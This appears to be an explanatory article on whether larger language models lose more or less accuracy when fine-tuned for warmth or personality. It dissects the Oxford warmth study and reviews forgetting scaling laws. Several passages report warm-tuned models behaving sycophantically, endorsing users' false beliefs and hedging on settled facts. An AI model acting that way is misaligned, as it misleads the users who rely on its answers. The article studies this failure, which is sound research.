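# Do larger language models lose more or less accuracy when they are trained to have a personality?

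## What personality tuning is and how its cost in accuracy is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Personality tuning is further training that changes how such a model speaks, for example how warm, formal or playful it sounds, while it remains the same assistant. Developers also call this persona training or character training. It can make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that all five models they trained to sound warmer gave more wrong answers afterwards. It is not yet clear whether larger models lose more accuracy, less, or about the same amount.

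The question matters in practice because companies keep adding designed personalities to ever stronger models. In November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), OpenAI gave ChatGPT a more conversational tone and presets such as "Friendly" and "Quirky" in the same update that made it work longer on complex tasks. In May 2026, the company made its default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, both more accurate and more personal, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Mirchandani's *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (2026) reported that a June update made the same model still more conversational. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe".

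Most controlled experiments use small models that a university group can afford to train. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models, all below 10 billion parameters, citing limited computing power. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Nobody can safely apply results from such models to a commercial flagship model without knowing how the accuracy loss changes with size.

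### How developers train a personality

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network, and "8B" in a model's name means it has about 8 billion of them. During pretraining, a developer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. Most of the facts the model can state come from this stage. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on requests paired with suitable replies.

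Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model to imitate example replies. Researchers often combine it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the computing resources needed by keeping the original parameters fixed and training only small added matrices. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of replies, and researchers use their choices to train a second model that scores replies. They then train the original model to produce high-scoring replies more often. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the compared pairs directly, without a scoring model.

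Warmth fine-tuning, the kind of personality tuning at the centre of the debate, uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model on replies that another model has rewritten to sound friendlier and more empathetic. The rewriting instructions, included in the preprint of the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), require the rewriter to "Preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change", and also to offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings. The rewritten replies should therefore differ from the originals only in manner, so if a model trained on them gets more facts wrong, that is an unintended effect of the training.

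Maiya and colleagues used a longer procedure to train eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one. They first wrote a "constitution" for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements describing its character. A larger teacher model then answered a set of prompts in character, the model in training answered the same prompts as it normally would, and the researchers used DPO to shift the model towards the teacher's replies. The partly trained model then wrote 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those. It is hard to judge how closely either method resembles commercial practice. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a web summary with the same title as the warmth study, calls character training a "largely undocumented process".

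Personality tuning differs from role-play, in which a model takes on the identity of a real or fictional person, or an explicit role such as tutor or therapist. The difference matters for accuracy because a false statement about the four humours may be appropriate for a model playing a medieval physician but is an error when a warm assistant makes it.

A system prompt is a block of instructions that an operator places before the conversation. Unlike training, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Maiya and colleagues compared the two methods by adding instructions to drop any role-play and respond naturally, in eight different wordings. A separate classifier then tried to identify the intended persona from each reply. Models with only a system prompt often went back to the style of a generic helpful assistant, while the trained models more often stayed in character. Experiments that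 use prompts to make models warmer therefore give only indirect evidence about the effects of training.

### Size, capability and generation

A model's size is its number of parameters, and its capability is how well it performs on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability tends to rise with size, but it also rises with better data and training, so a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. Maiya and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Before any personality tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.1%, while the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4%.

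The gap can be much wider between models of equal size. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, Shi and colleagues recorded 83% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B before tuning. Some of that difference may be due to the prompt's wording, since a longer system prompt that asked for warmth raised the Llama model's score to about 65%. Even so, equal size is a weak reason to expect two models to respond alike to further training.

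A model generation is one release in a family's sequence, such as Qwen2.5 or its successor, Qwen3. A new generation usually brings new data and a new training recipe, whatever the model's size, so comparisons of released models tend to mix the effects of parameter count, data and recipe. For example, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) covers 49 models from eight families in emotional-support conversations, and a difference between any two of them could come from any of these factors.

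De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how readily 56 existing models, with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters, give up a correct answer under social pressure. To separate the effect of size from differences between model families, they gave each family its own baseline in their statistical model, treating Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 as separate families. They did not tune any of the models to have a personality.

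A direct test would train the same personality into models of many sizes from a single generation, using the same data and settings. No published study appears to have done this. The closest comparison is between two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose that a model gives wrong answers to a share *p* of questions before tuning and to a share *q* afterwards. Researchers report the change in three ways:

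- The difference in percentage points (pp) is *q* − *p*.
- The relative rise in errors is (*q* − *p*) / *p*.
- The odds ratio is [*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)], the odds of an error after tuning divided by the odds before. A value of 1 means no change.

These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example, model A is small and makes many errors, and model B is larger and makes few.

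| | Errors before | Errors after | Percentage points | Relative rise | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 36% | 6 | 20% | about 1.31 |
| Model B | 5% | 8% | 3 | 60% | about 1.65 |

Model A loses twice as much accuracy as model B in percentage points, but model B loses three times as much in relative terms, and its odds of an error rise more than model A's. Someone could cite the first comparison to argue that larger models are safer to tune, or the other two to argue the opposite, without making an arithmetical mistake.

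The choice between percentage points and odds matters because larger models usually start with fewer errors. If tuning multiplied the odds of an error by 1.5 in every model, a model that began at 40% errors would rise to 50%, a loss of 10 points of accuracy. A model that began at 4% would rise to about 5.9%, a loss of less than 2 points. A chart in percentage points would show the loss shrinking as models get larger, even though tuning had changed the odds by the same factor in every model.

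The right measure depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many more wrong answers its users will receive needs percentage points. The odds ratio is often better for comparing how strongly tuning affects models that differ in starting accuracy, but ratios become unstable when errors are rare. For example, on a test of 500 questions, model B would make 25 errors before tuning and 40 after, which is a 60% rise in errors and a loss of 3 percentage points. Five more errors after tuning would increase the rise to 80% and the loss to 4 points.

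The same effect can look much larger or smaller depending on the measure. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth fine-tuning raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and that the average relative rise in errors was 60.3%. Their regression coefficient of 0.4266 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53. Public accounts also mix up these measures. The paper describes error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, whereas the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), refers to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would raise its error rate to 22%, while an increase of 10 percentage points would raise it to 30%.

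### What kind of accuracy is lost

A higher error rate can have several causes, and model size may not affect them all in the same way. One cause is forgetting, where the tuned model no longer produces a fact that it produced before, even when the question is neutral and the tone of the answer doesn't matter. Researchers test for this by giving the model standard exams such as MMLU before and after tuning.

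A model may also retain a fact but leave it out of its answers. In an example from the press release by Rocher and colleagues, a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered yes and pointed to the evidence, while the warm model replied that there were many differing opinions, even though the user had expressed no view to agree with. The warm model had probably not lost all trace of such a well-known fact, though one reply cannot prove this. The MASK benchmark, a test of honesty, addresses the problem more systematically. According to Shi and colleagues, it first elicits a model's stated belief and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure.

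Tests of general knowledge, such as MMLU, can miss this sort of change. Maiya and colleagues conclude that their character training does not degrade general capability, and their MMLU results for the loving persona mostly support this. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.1% before training and 74.4% after. But its score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions. On the same test, Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed and Gemma 3 4B's improved. The Qwen result calls for some caution because the model also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. This suggests that the training may have changed how the model handles test formats as well as what it treats as true.

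Yielding to a user's false belief, which researchers call sycophancy, is a separate failure. De Marez and colleagues use the term factual sycophancy for cases where a model abandons a correct, verifiable answer under social pressure. In another example from the press release, a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and said they thought he had. The original model corrected the claim, but the warm model supported it.

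A model that appears to agree with a mistaken user may be sycophantic, or it may never have known the answer. To separate the two, Ibrahim and colleagues ask the model each question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is London". Questions that the model gets wrong in both versions cancel out, leaving the errors that the user's statement caused. De Marez and colleagues instead start by removing questions that the model doesn't seem to know. They keep a question only if the model answers it correctly at least once in 20 free attempts, and a pair of true and false answers only if the model gives the true one the higher probability under a neutral prompt.

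### The main answers

Larger models may lose less accuracy from personality tuning because fine-tuning erases less of what they know, or because they are harder to pressure into abandoning true answers. De Marez and colleagues provide much of the evidence for the second explanation. Larger models may instead lose as much or more, because they learn more faithfully from human writing how people soften the truth to keep a relationship pleasant. Shi and colleagues trace much of the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the text used for fine-tuning and the tasks used for testing. Another view is that a model's generation matters more than its parameter count.

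## The Oxford warmth experiment, model by model

Any answer has to account for one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, posted as a preprint in July 2025 and published in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026. They chose models of different sizes and designs to check that any effect of warmth fine-tuning was not limited to one model, and did not set out to measure how the loss of accuracy changes with size. But the preprint lists each model's accuracy under many conditions, so readers can check whether the larger ones lost less.

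### How the researchers trained and tested the models

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. The researchers filtered out explicit material, sorted the rest by type of request, such as factual, creative or technical, and drew equally from each type. This left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They included refusals so that the training would not teach the models to accept harmful requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote every reply in a warmer style, and the researchers compared 50 of the new replies with the originals to check that the content had stayed the same.

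The Oxford researchers trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B from Meta, Qwen-2.5-32B from Alibaba, Mistral-Small from Mistral AI, and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Mistral-Small has 22 billion parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409*. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size.

The researchers trained each model for up to ten epochs, or passes through the data. They measured warmth with a score that compares how likely a reply is to follow words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". The scores rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its two-epoch version. Human raters also found the tuned models' replies warmer.

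The test questions came from four sets. The researchers took 500 questions each from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge; TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions; and MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions. They reworded the MedQA questions so that an anonymous patient became, for example, the user's brother. They also used all 125 questions from the disinformation part of MASK, which ask about conspiracy theories and other false claims. The models answered in free text, as they would in a chat.

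The researchers put each question in 18 ways. A message contained the question alone or added one of eight kinds of personal remark. Three kinds expressed an emotion (sadness, anger or happiness), three described how the user related to the model (as a close friend, an admirer or a superior), and two made the stakes high or low. A sad user might begin, "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Each of the nine versions appeared both with and without a false belief about the answer.

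GPT-4o graded the answers leniently, counting an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right one. On a sample of 235 answers, it agreed with one human rater 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 96% of the time. The researchers excluded refusals, except on the disinformation questions, where they counted them as correct.

### The average losses

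On questions with no added personal remark or false belief, warmth fine-tuning raised errors by 7.43 percentage points. The rise was larger on medical questions (8.6 points) and popular misconceptions (8.4) than on disinformation (5.4) and general knowledge (4.9).

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness had no statistically significant effect on the gap. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

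Only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on plain questions, averaged over the four question sets. The paper's range of 10 to 30 points must therefore describe the worse combinations of model, question set and user message, not a typical result.

### Ruling out other explanations

To check whether warmth training had weakened the models' general abilities, Ibrahim and colleagues gave them two standard tests before and after it. On the GSM8K math problems, no model's score moved by more than 3 points. On MMLU, Llama-8B fell 8.6 points, from 63.8% to 55.2%, which the researchers take as a sign that smaller models may be more easily damaged by fine-tuning. GPT-4o fell about 2 points, and the other three models held steady or improved slightly.

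The MMLU result is the experiment's best evidence that small models lose more general knowledge, but it comes from one model, Llama-8B, which lost almost no accuracy on plain questions. The difference may be due to the marking program, which searched the MMLU answers for set patterns. A model that had become chattier could therefore lose marks without losing knowledge.

Reply length explains very little of the accuracy loss. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. But after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth fine-tuning still raised errors by 6.99 points.

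The most important control was cold fine-tuning, which tested whether any fine-tuning on this material would lower accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of conditions. The researchers concluded that warmth itself was probably responsible for the loss, but Shi and colleagues later found that training on similar conversations with no change of tone also lowered accuracy.

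The comparison between sizes also depends on whether the warm models are measured against the original models or the cold ones. In the preprint, cold fine-tuning raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from about 78% to 85% but lowered Qwen-32B's from about 83% to 81%. Qwen-32B therefore lost about twice as much from warmth as Llama-70B when compared with the original models (9.7 points against 4.8), but Llama-70B lost more when compared with the cold models (11.7 points against 8.4). The cold models are arguably the fairer baseline, because their training used the same conversations. The researchers did not train cold versions of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, so it is unclear whether Llama-8B's fall on MMLU came from warmth or would have followed any fine-tuning of this kind.

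Finally, the researchers tried making the same three models warm without training them. They gave the models a system prompt containing the warmth instructions that GPT-4o had followed when it rewrote the replies. Accuracy often fell, but less sharply and less consistently than after fine-tuning. In the preprint, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions but lost 3.7 when a sad user stated a false belief. A warm manner therefore doesn't always make Llama-70B less accurate. How the model learned that manner, or what else it learned with it, also mattered.

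### The losses in each model

The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost in four conditions, averaged over the four question sets. The models are ordered from the smallest to what is probably the largest. The figures come from the preprint and match the *Nature* version where the two can be compared, including the averages over the five models, which are a loss of 6.8 points on plain questions and 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. The 6.8 is lower than the headline 7.43 probably because it gives the small disinformation set as much weight as each of the other three.

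| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| Mistral-Small (22B) | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |
| Llama-70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |

No column rises or falls steadily with size. On plain questions, the smallest model, Llama-8B, lost the least accuracy, and the second smallest, Mistral-Small, lost the most. Among the four larger models, the losses shrink as size increases, from 15.11 points to 4.09, but four unrelated numbers would fall in descending order by chance one time in 24. There is also no good reason to leave out Llama-8B, the only model below 20 billion parameters.

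The effect of the user's sadness also varied between models. It more than doubled the accuracy loss in Qwen-32B and both Llama models. In Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the loss was smaller when the user was sad than when the question came alone. The widely reported finding that warm models do worst with sad users is true on average, but that average depends on three of the five models.

The models also differed widely in how many errors they made before fine-tuning, which these percentage points don't show. The next table gives the error rates before and after warmth fine-tuning in the mildest condition and one of the harshest, with the relative rise in errors and the odds ratio calculated from those rates.

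| Model | Plain: errors before and after | Relative rise | Odds ratio | Sad with false belief: errors before and after | Relative rise | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 29.3% → 29.5% | 1% | 1.01 | 33.6% → 48.6% | 45% | 1.87 |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% → 32.1% | 89% | 2.31 | 25.5% → 39.4% | 54% | 1.90 |
| Qwen-32B | 17.3% → 27.0% | 56% | 1.77 | 23.2% → 50.7% | 119% | 3.41 |
| Llama-70B | 21.5% → 26.3% | 22% | 1.30 | 28.1% → 38.3% | 36% | 1.59 |
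| GPT-4o | 8.2% → 12.2% | 50% | 1.57 | 10.8% → 17.7% | 64% | 1.78 |

GPT-4o's rank varies the most between measures. When a sad user stated a false belief, it lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but its errors rose by 64%, the second-largest relative rise after Qwen-32B. It ranked fourth by odds ratio. On plain questions, it lost slightly fewer percentage points than Llama-70B, but its relative rise in errors and its odds ratio were both larger.

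GPT-4o made fewer errors after warmth fine-tuning than any other model made before fine-tuning. But its odds ratios provide no evidence that it was unusually resistant to the effect of tuning.

### The two Llama models

Comparing Llama-8B with Llama-70B is the closest the experiment comes to isolating the effect of size. Both models went through the same warmth fine-tuning, and Llama-70B has almost nine times as many parameters.

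The larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one on plain questions (4.76 points against 0.25), but less when a sad user stated a false belief (10.18 points against 15.06). The odds ratios show the same reversal, so it does not depend on the measure.

The other conditions do not clearly support the idea that small models are safe until someone puts pressure on them. Across all 18 conditions, Llama-8B lost more percentage points in nine and Llama-70B lost more in the other nine. The average loss was 5.8 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. Measured by odds ratio, the larger model had the larger loss in 13 of the 18 conditions, partly because it started with fewer errors. These counts need some caution because the same questions appear in every condition and several of the differences are tiny. An accuracy of about 75% measured on 1,625 questions can be off by around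 2 points by chance. Still, the results for this pair give no sign that having nine times as many parameters reduced the overall loss.

Llama-8B and Llama-70B differ more clearly in sycophancy. When a user added a false belief to an otherwise plain question, Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 4.0 points before warmth tuning and by 9.0 points after, so tuning made it much more likely to agree with the user. Llama-70B was more sycophantic than Llama-8B before tuning, but tuning did not make it worse. Its accuracy fell by 6.7 points before and 6.4 points after.

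Across all nine kinds of message, a false belief added an average of 3.1 points to the loss that warmth caused in Llama-8B and 1.3 points to the loss in Llama-70B. This fits the idea that larger models are better at keeping correct answers under pressure. But the evidence is from only one pair of models, and the others do not continue the pattern. On otherwise plain questions, a false belief added 3.5 points to the loss in Qwen-32B and 2.7 points in GPT-4o, but reduced the loss by 1.7 points in Mistral-Small.

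When users stated a false belief, Llama-8B lost an average of 7.3 points of accuracy over all nine kinds of message, and Llama-70B lost 7.0. The two models between them in size, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, lost 13.6 and 17.2 points. Whatever Meta did differently from Mistral AI and Alibaba when it built its models seems to have mattered more here than the number of parameters.

### Why five models cannot show a size trend

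Apart from the Llama pair, every comparison in the experiment is between models from different companies. With so few models, no statistical method can separate the effect of size from the effects of the companies' data and training recipes. The researchers collected 439,792 answers, which makes the estimate of warmth's average effect quite precise. But the experiment has only five data points on the effect of size, no matter how many questions each model answers.

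The researchers also trained GPT-4o differently from the other four models. They used LoRA on those four, whose parameters are public, but had to use OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for GPT-4o, which they report adjusts all of the model's parameters. OpenAI does not reveal the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and lets customers change it only by a multiplier. The researchers tried several multipliers until GPT-4o grew warmer at about the same pace as the other models. This was a sensible way to match warmth, but two training methods can produce equally warm models and still affect accuracy differently.

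GPT-4o may have had another advantage because it rewrote the training replies. It was therefore fine-tuned on its own writing, while the other four models were fine-tuned on GPT-4o's. A model that has to change its writing style less might also lose less accuracy. The experiment didn't test this, but it is another reason not to attribute GPT-4o's small loss in percentage points to its size.

Among the other four models, identical settings did not guarantee equal treatment. To each matrix of numbers *W* that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the tuned model uses

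*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and *α* scales the change. The researchers set *r* to 8 and *α* to 16 for every model. If *W* is square with *d* rows, it has *d*² numbers and LoRA trains 2*rd*, a ratio of 2*r*/*d*. That ratio is 0.4% with 4,000 rows and 0.2% with 8,000. Larger models usually have wider matrices, so the same rank gives them proportionally less room to change. This might have protected the larger models from losing accuracy, or made no difference, since all of them became warmer. Only an experiment that varied the rank could show which is true.

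The four models also shared one learning rate, 0.00001, but a rate that suits one model can be too low or too high for another. For *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate separately in every condition, so that a poor choice would not distort the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues had less need to do this because they were mainly comparing each model with its own earlier version, but the shared rate is a real weakness when comparing one model's accuracy loss with another's.

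The original models also had different error rates on plain questions, 8% for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama-8B. A weak model has fewer correct answers to lose, and those may be to easier questions, which it is less likely to start getting wrong. A strong model also answers many difficult questions correctly, though perhaps only narrowly. Odds ratios adjust for the difference in error rates, but not for the difference in which questions each model originally got right.

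The researchers dropped refusals from the scoring, which affected some models more than others. According to the preprint, the original Llama-8B declined to answer 708 times out of 14,000 on MedQA across all conditions, while the warm version declined only 56 times. For Llama-70B, the number fell from 633 to 50. The original Llama models were therefore scored only on the medical questions they answered, while the warm versions were scored on nearly all of them. If the original models declined the harder questions, this would make the warm versions look worse by comparison.

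Mistral-Small, by contrast, declined more often after warmth fine-tuning on all four question sets. On TriviaQA, its refusals rose from 14 to 147. Refusals are a small share of the total, and for the Llama models they could shift the average loss by little more than a point. But a shift of that size matters for Llama-8B on plain questions, where the recorded loss is only a quarter of a point, so it is not safe to conclude that warmth made that model any less accurate on them.

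### What "all sizes" means

Ibrahim and colleagues write that the pattern held across all the architectures and sizes they tested, "from 8 billion to trillions of parameters", and they make a similar claim in their web summary. The direction of the effect is well supported, because all five models lost accuracy on average, and the losses were substantial in every model when users expressed emotions or false beliefs.

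It is not a statement about how large the loss is at each size, and the statistical analysis behind the headline figure could not have supported one. The researchers estimated the average effect with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an error:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × warm + *β*₂ × question set + *β*₃ × model.

*p* is the probability of a wrong answer, and "warm" is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for an original one. The *β*₃ term gives each model its own starting error rate. But there is only one *β*₁, so in this equation warmth multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor in every model. That factor is about 1.53, while the models' separate odds ratios on plain questions range from 1.01 to 2.31. Testing whether the effect grows or shrinks with size would have required another term, "warm" multiplied by some measure of size, and many more models to estimate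 it.

The stated range of sizes is also doubtful. Only GPT-4o could have trillions of parameters, since the next largest model has 70 billion. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts GPT-4o at around 200 billion. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, based this estimate on speed and price. GPT-4o produced text at least about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models write) for it, against $60 for the original GPT-4, which Erdil took to have 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil inferred that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of the original GPT-4's size.

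Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even double that would be 400 billion parameters, well short of a trillion. If the estimate is roughly right, the experiment covers about a 25-fold range of sizes, compared with 250-fold for a range from 8 billion to 2 trillion. The paper also counts five model families, but two of its five models are Llamas of the same generation. Its results therefore cover four families and sizes from 8 billion to perhaps a few hundred billion parameters. They don't show what warmth fine-tuning does to larger models.

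## The case that larger models lose less because fine-tuning erases less of what they know

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store a language model's knowledge. If a small model already uses nearly all of its parameters, it can learn a new manner of speaking only by overwriting some of that knowledge. A larger model may have room to learn the new manner while keeping most of its knowledge. If so, larger models should lose less accuracy from personality tuning, even on plain questions. Several experiments support the general claim that larger models forget less, but more recent ones suggest that size often matters less than how developers train the model.

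### How new training damages old knowledge

Fine-tuning changes a model in small steps. At each step, the training program measures the model's prediction error, called the loss, on a few examples. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The calculation uses only those examples. If a parameter affects both how warm the model sounds and whether it recalls the capital of Australia, training for warmth therefore adjusts it only to make the model sound warmer, even if the change makes recall worse.

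Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, *g* for the gradient of the error on the new text (the list of how strongly each parameter affects it), and *η* for the learning rate. One step changes *θ* to *θ* − *ηg*, and the error on the old text changes by approximately

−*η*(*g* · *h*) + ½*η*² *g*ᵀ*Hg*.

Here *h* is the gradient of the error on the old text, and *H* is the curvature of that error, or how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from their current values. If the old and new texts require similar parameter changes, *g* · *h* is positive and the step reduces the error on both. But long pretraining leaves *h* close to zero, because the model has already made most of the easy improvements on the old text. The curvature term then determines how the old error changes. This term usually increases the error, and it quadruples when the learning rate doubles.

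A toy example shows why extra parameters might reduce forgetting. Suppose a model's answer to an old question is a single parameter, *w*, which training has set to the correct value of 1. Its answer to a new question is *w* plus the sum of *m* spare parameters, which all start at 0, and the correct new answer is 0. Gradient training on the new question changes all these parameters by the same amount, so *w* falls by 1/(*m* + 1). With no spare parameters, *w* falls to 0 and the model loses the old answer completely. With one spare parameter, *w* falls to 0.5, and with nine it falls only to 0.9. Nothing in the training protects the old answer, but *w* changes less when more parameters share the change.

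In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on real but tiny language models. They pretrained models of several sizes until all had the same prediction error, then fine-tuned them on text in another language. The larger models forgot less. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained on more text forgot more. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English as long as fine-tuning penalized changes to its old predictions, but a model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the penalty.

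These results suggest that the protection comes from unused capacity, which depends on the amount of pretraining as well as on size. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. Developers who want a model to be cheap to run often train a small one on a huge amount of text, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, which brings it closer to that limit. A large model will therefore have more unused capacity than a small one trained on the same text, but it could also be nearly full after very long pretraining. Most of the models in these tests had no more than 46 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama-8B.

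### A formula for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a result from quantities such as model size. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, produced one for forgetting. They pretrained five models with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and scientific papers, in amounts from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. In some runs they mixed in a little of the original pretraining data. After each of the 1,500 runs, they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting text of the kind it had seen in pretraining. Their formula is

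*L*after = *L*before + *A* × *D*^*β* / [(1 + *Bp*) × *N*]^*α* + *E*.

- *L*before and *L*after are the prediction errors on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning.
- *N* is the number of parameters in the model.
- *D* is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning set.
- *p* is the share of original pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture.
- *A*, *B*, *E*, *α* and *β* are positive constants, which the researchers fitted separately for each kind of text.

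In the formula, larger models forget less because model size, *N*, is in the denominator. The size of the fine-tuning set, *D*, is in the numerator because a bigger set takes longer to learn, which gives the model more time to drift. The formula predicted the error after fine-tuning to within about 0.5% on average.

Of the 12 kinds of text, the emails are perhaps the closest to conversation. Their values are 51 for *A*, 1,560 for *B*, 0.05 for *E*, 0.46 for *α* and 0.19 for *β*. A fine-tuning set of 900,000 tokens is probably about the size of the Oxford warmth data, if its 3,667 replies ran to a few hundred tokens each. For a set of that size, *A* × *D*^*β* is about 690. For the smallest model, *N*^*α* is about 3,180, so the predicted rise in error is 690/3,180 + 0.05, or 0.27. For the largest, *N*^*α* is about 15,400 and the predicted rise is 0.09. The table also gives the predictions for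 a mixture with 1% of the original data.

| Model | Rise in error, no original data | Rise in error, 1% original data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.06 |

If the error is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.27 means that the model gives the correct next token about 23% less probability than before, on a geometric average. A rise of 0.09 means about 9% less. The larger model forgets less, but adding 1% of the original data protects the small model almost as well as making it 31 times larger. In the formula, that 1% multiplies *N* by 1 + 1,560 × 0.01, or 16.6, as if the model had 16.6 times as many parameters.

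Marek and colleagues also found that replaying old data reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did. A developer doesn't need the original data, because a model can generate a substitute. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to write code in a hardware design language while penalizing any change in its predictions on ordinary text it had generated from an empty prompt. This almost eliminated its losses on three tests of science and general knowledge.

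Bethune and colleagues report that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. Prediction error falls quickly at the start of pretraining and slowly later on, so a modest rise in error can return a model to an early stage without an 80% loss of accuracy. The figure comes from fine-tuning on scientific papers, and according to the captions, those runs already included 1% of the original data. The paper's claim that 1% "prevents the model from forgetting" is therefore too strong for the smallest models. With 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula predicts that the 41-million-parameter model's error would rise by 0.68 without original data and still by 0.22 with 1%.

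One reason to be careful about using the formula for today's models is that the constant *E* doesn't shrink as models grow. It is about 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text, and the researchers attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. If the email formula held for much larger models, it would predict a rise of 0.07 for a model the size of Llama-8B and 0.06 for one the size of Llama-70B. Extrapolating this far is speculative, but it suggests that models could gain most of the benefit of size before they reach 8 billion parameters.

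The other is that the models differed in more than size. Bethune and colleagues set each model's fine-tuning learning rate at a thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate. The pretraining rate peaked at 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones, so the larger models took smaller steps in fine-tuning, which tends to reduce forgetting by itself. The larger models were also pretrained on more text, since every model got about 100 tokens per parameter. These differences may explain some of the benefit that the formula attributes to *N*.

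### Counting forgotten questions

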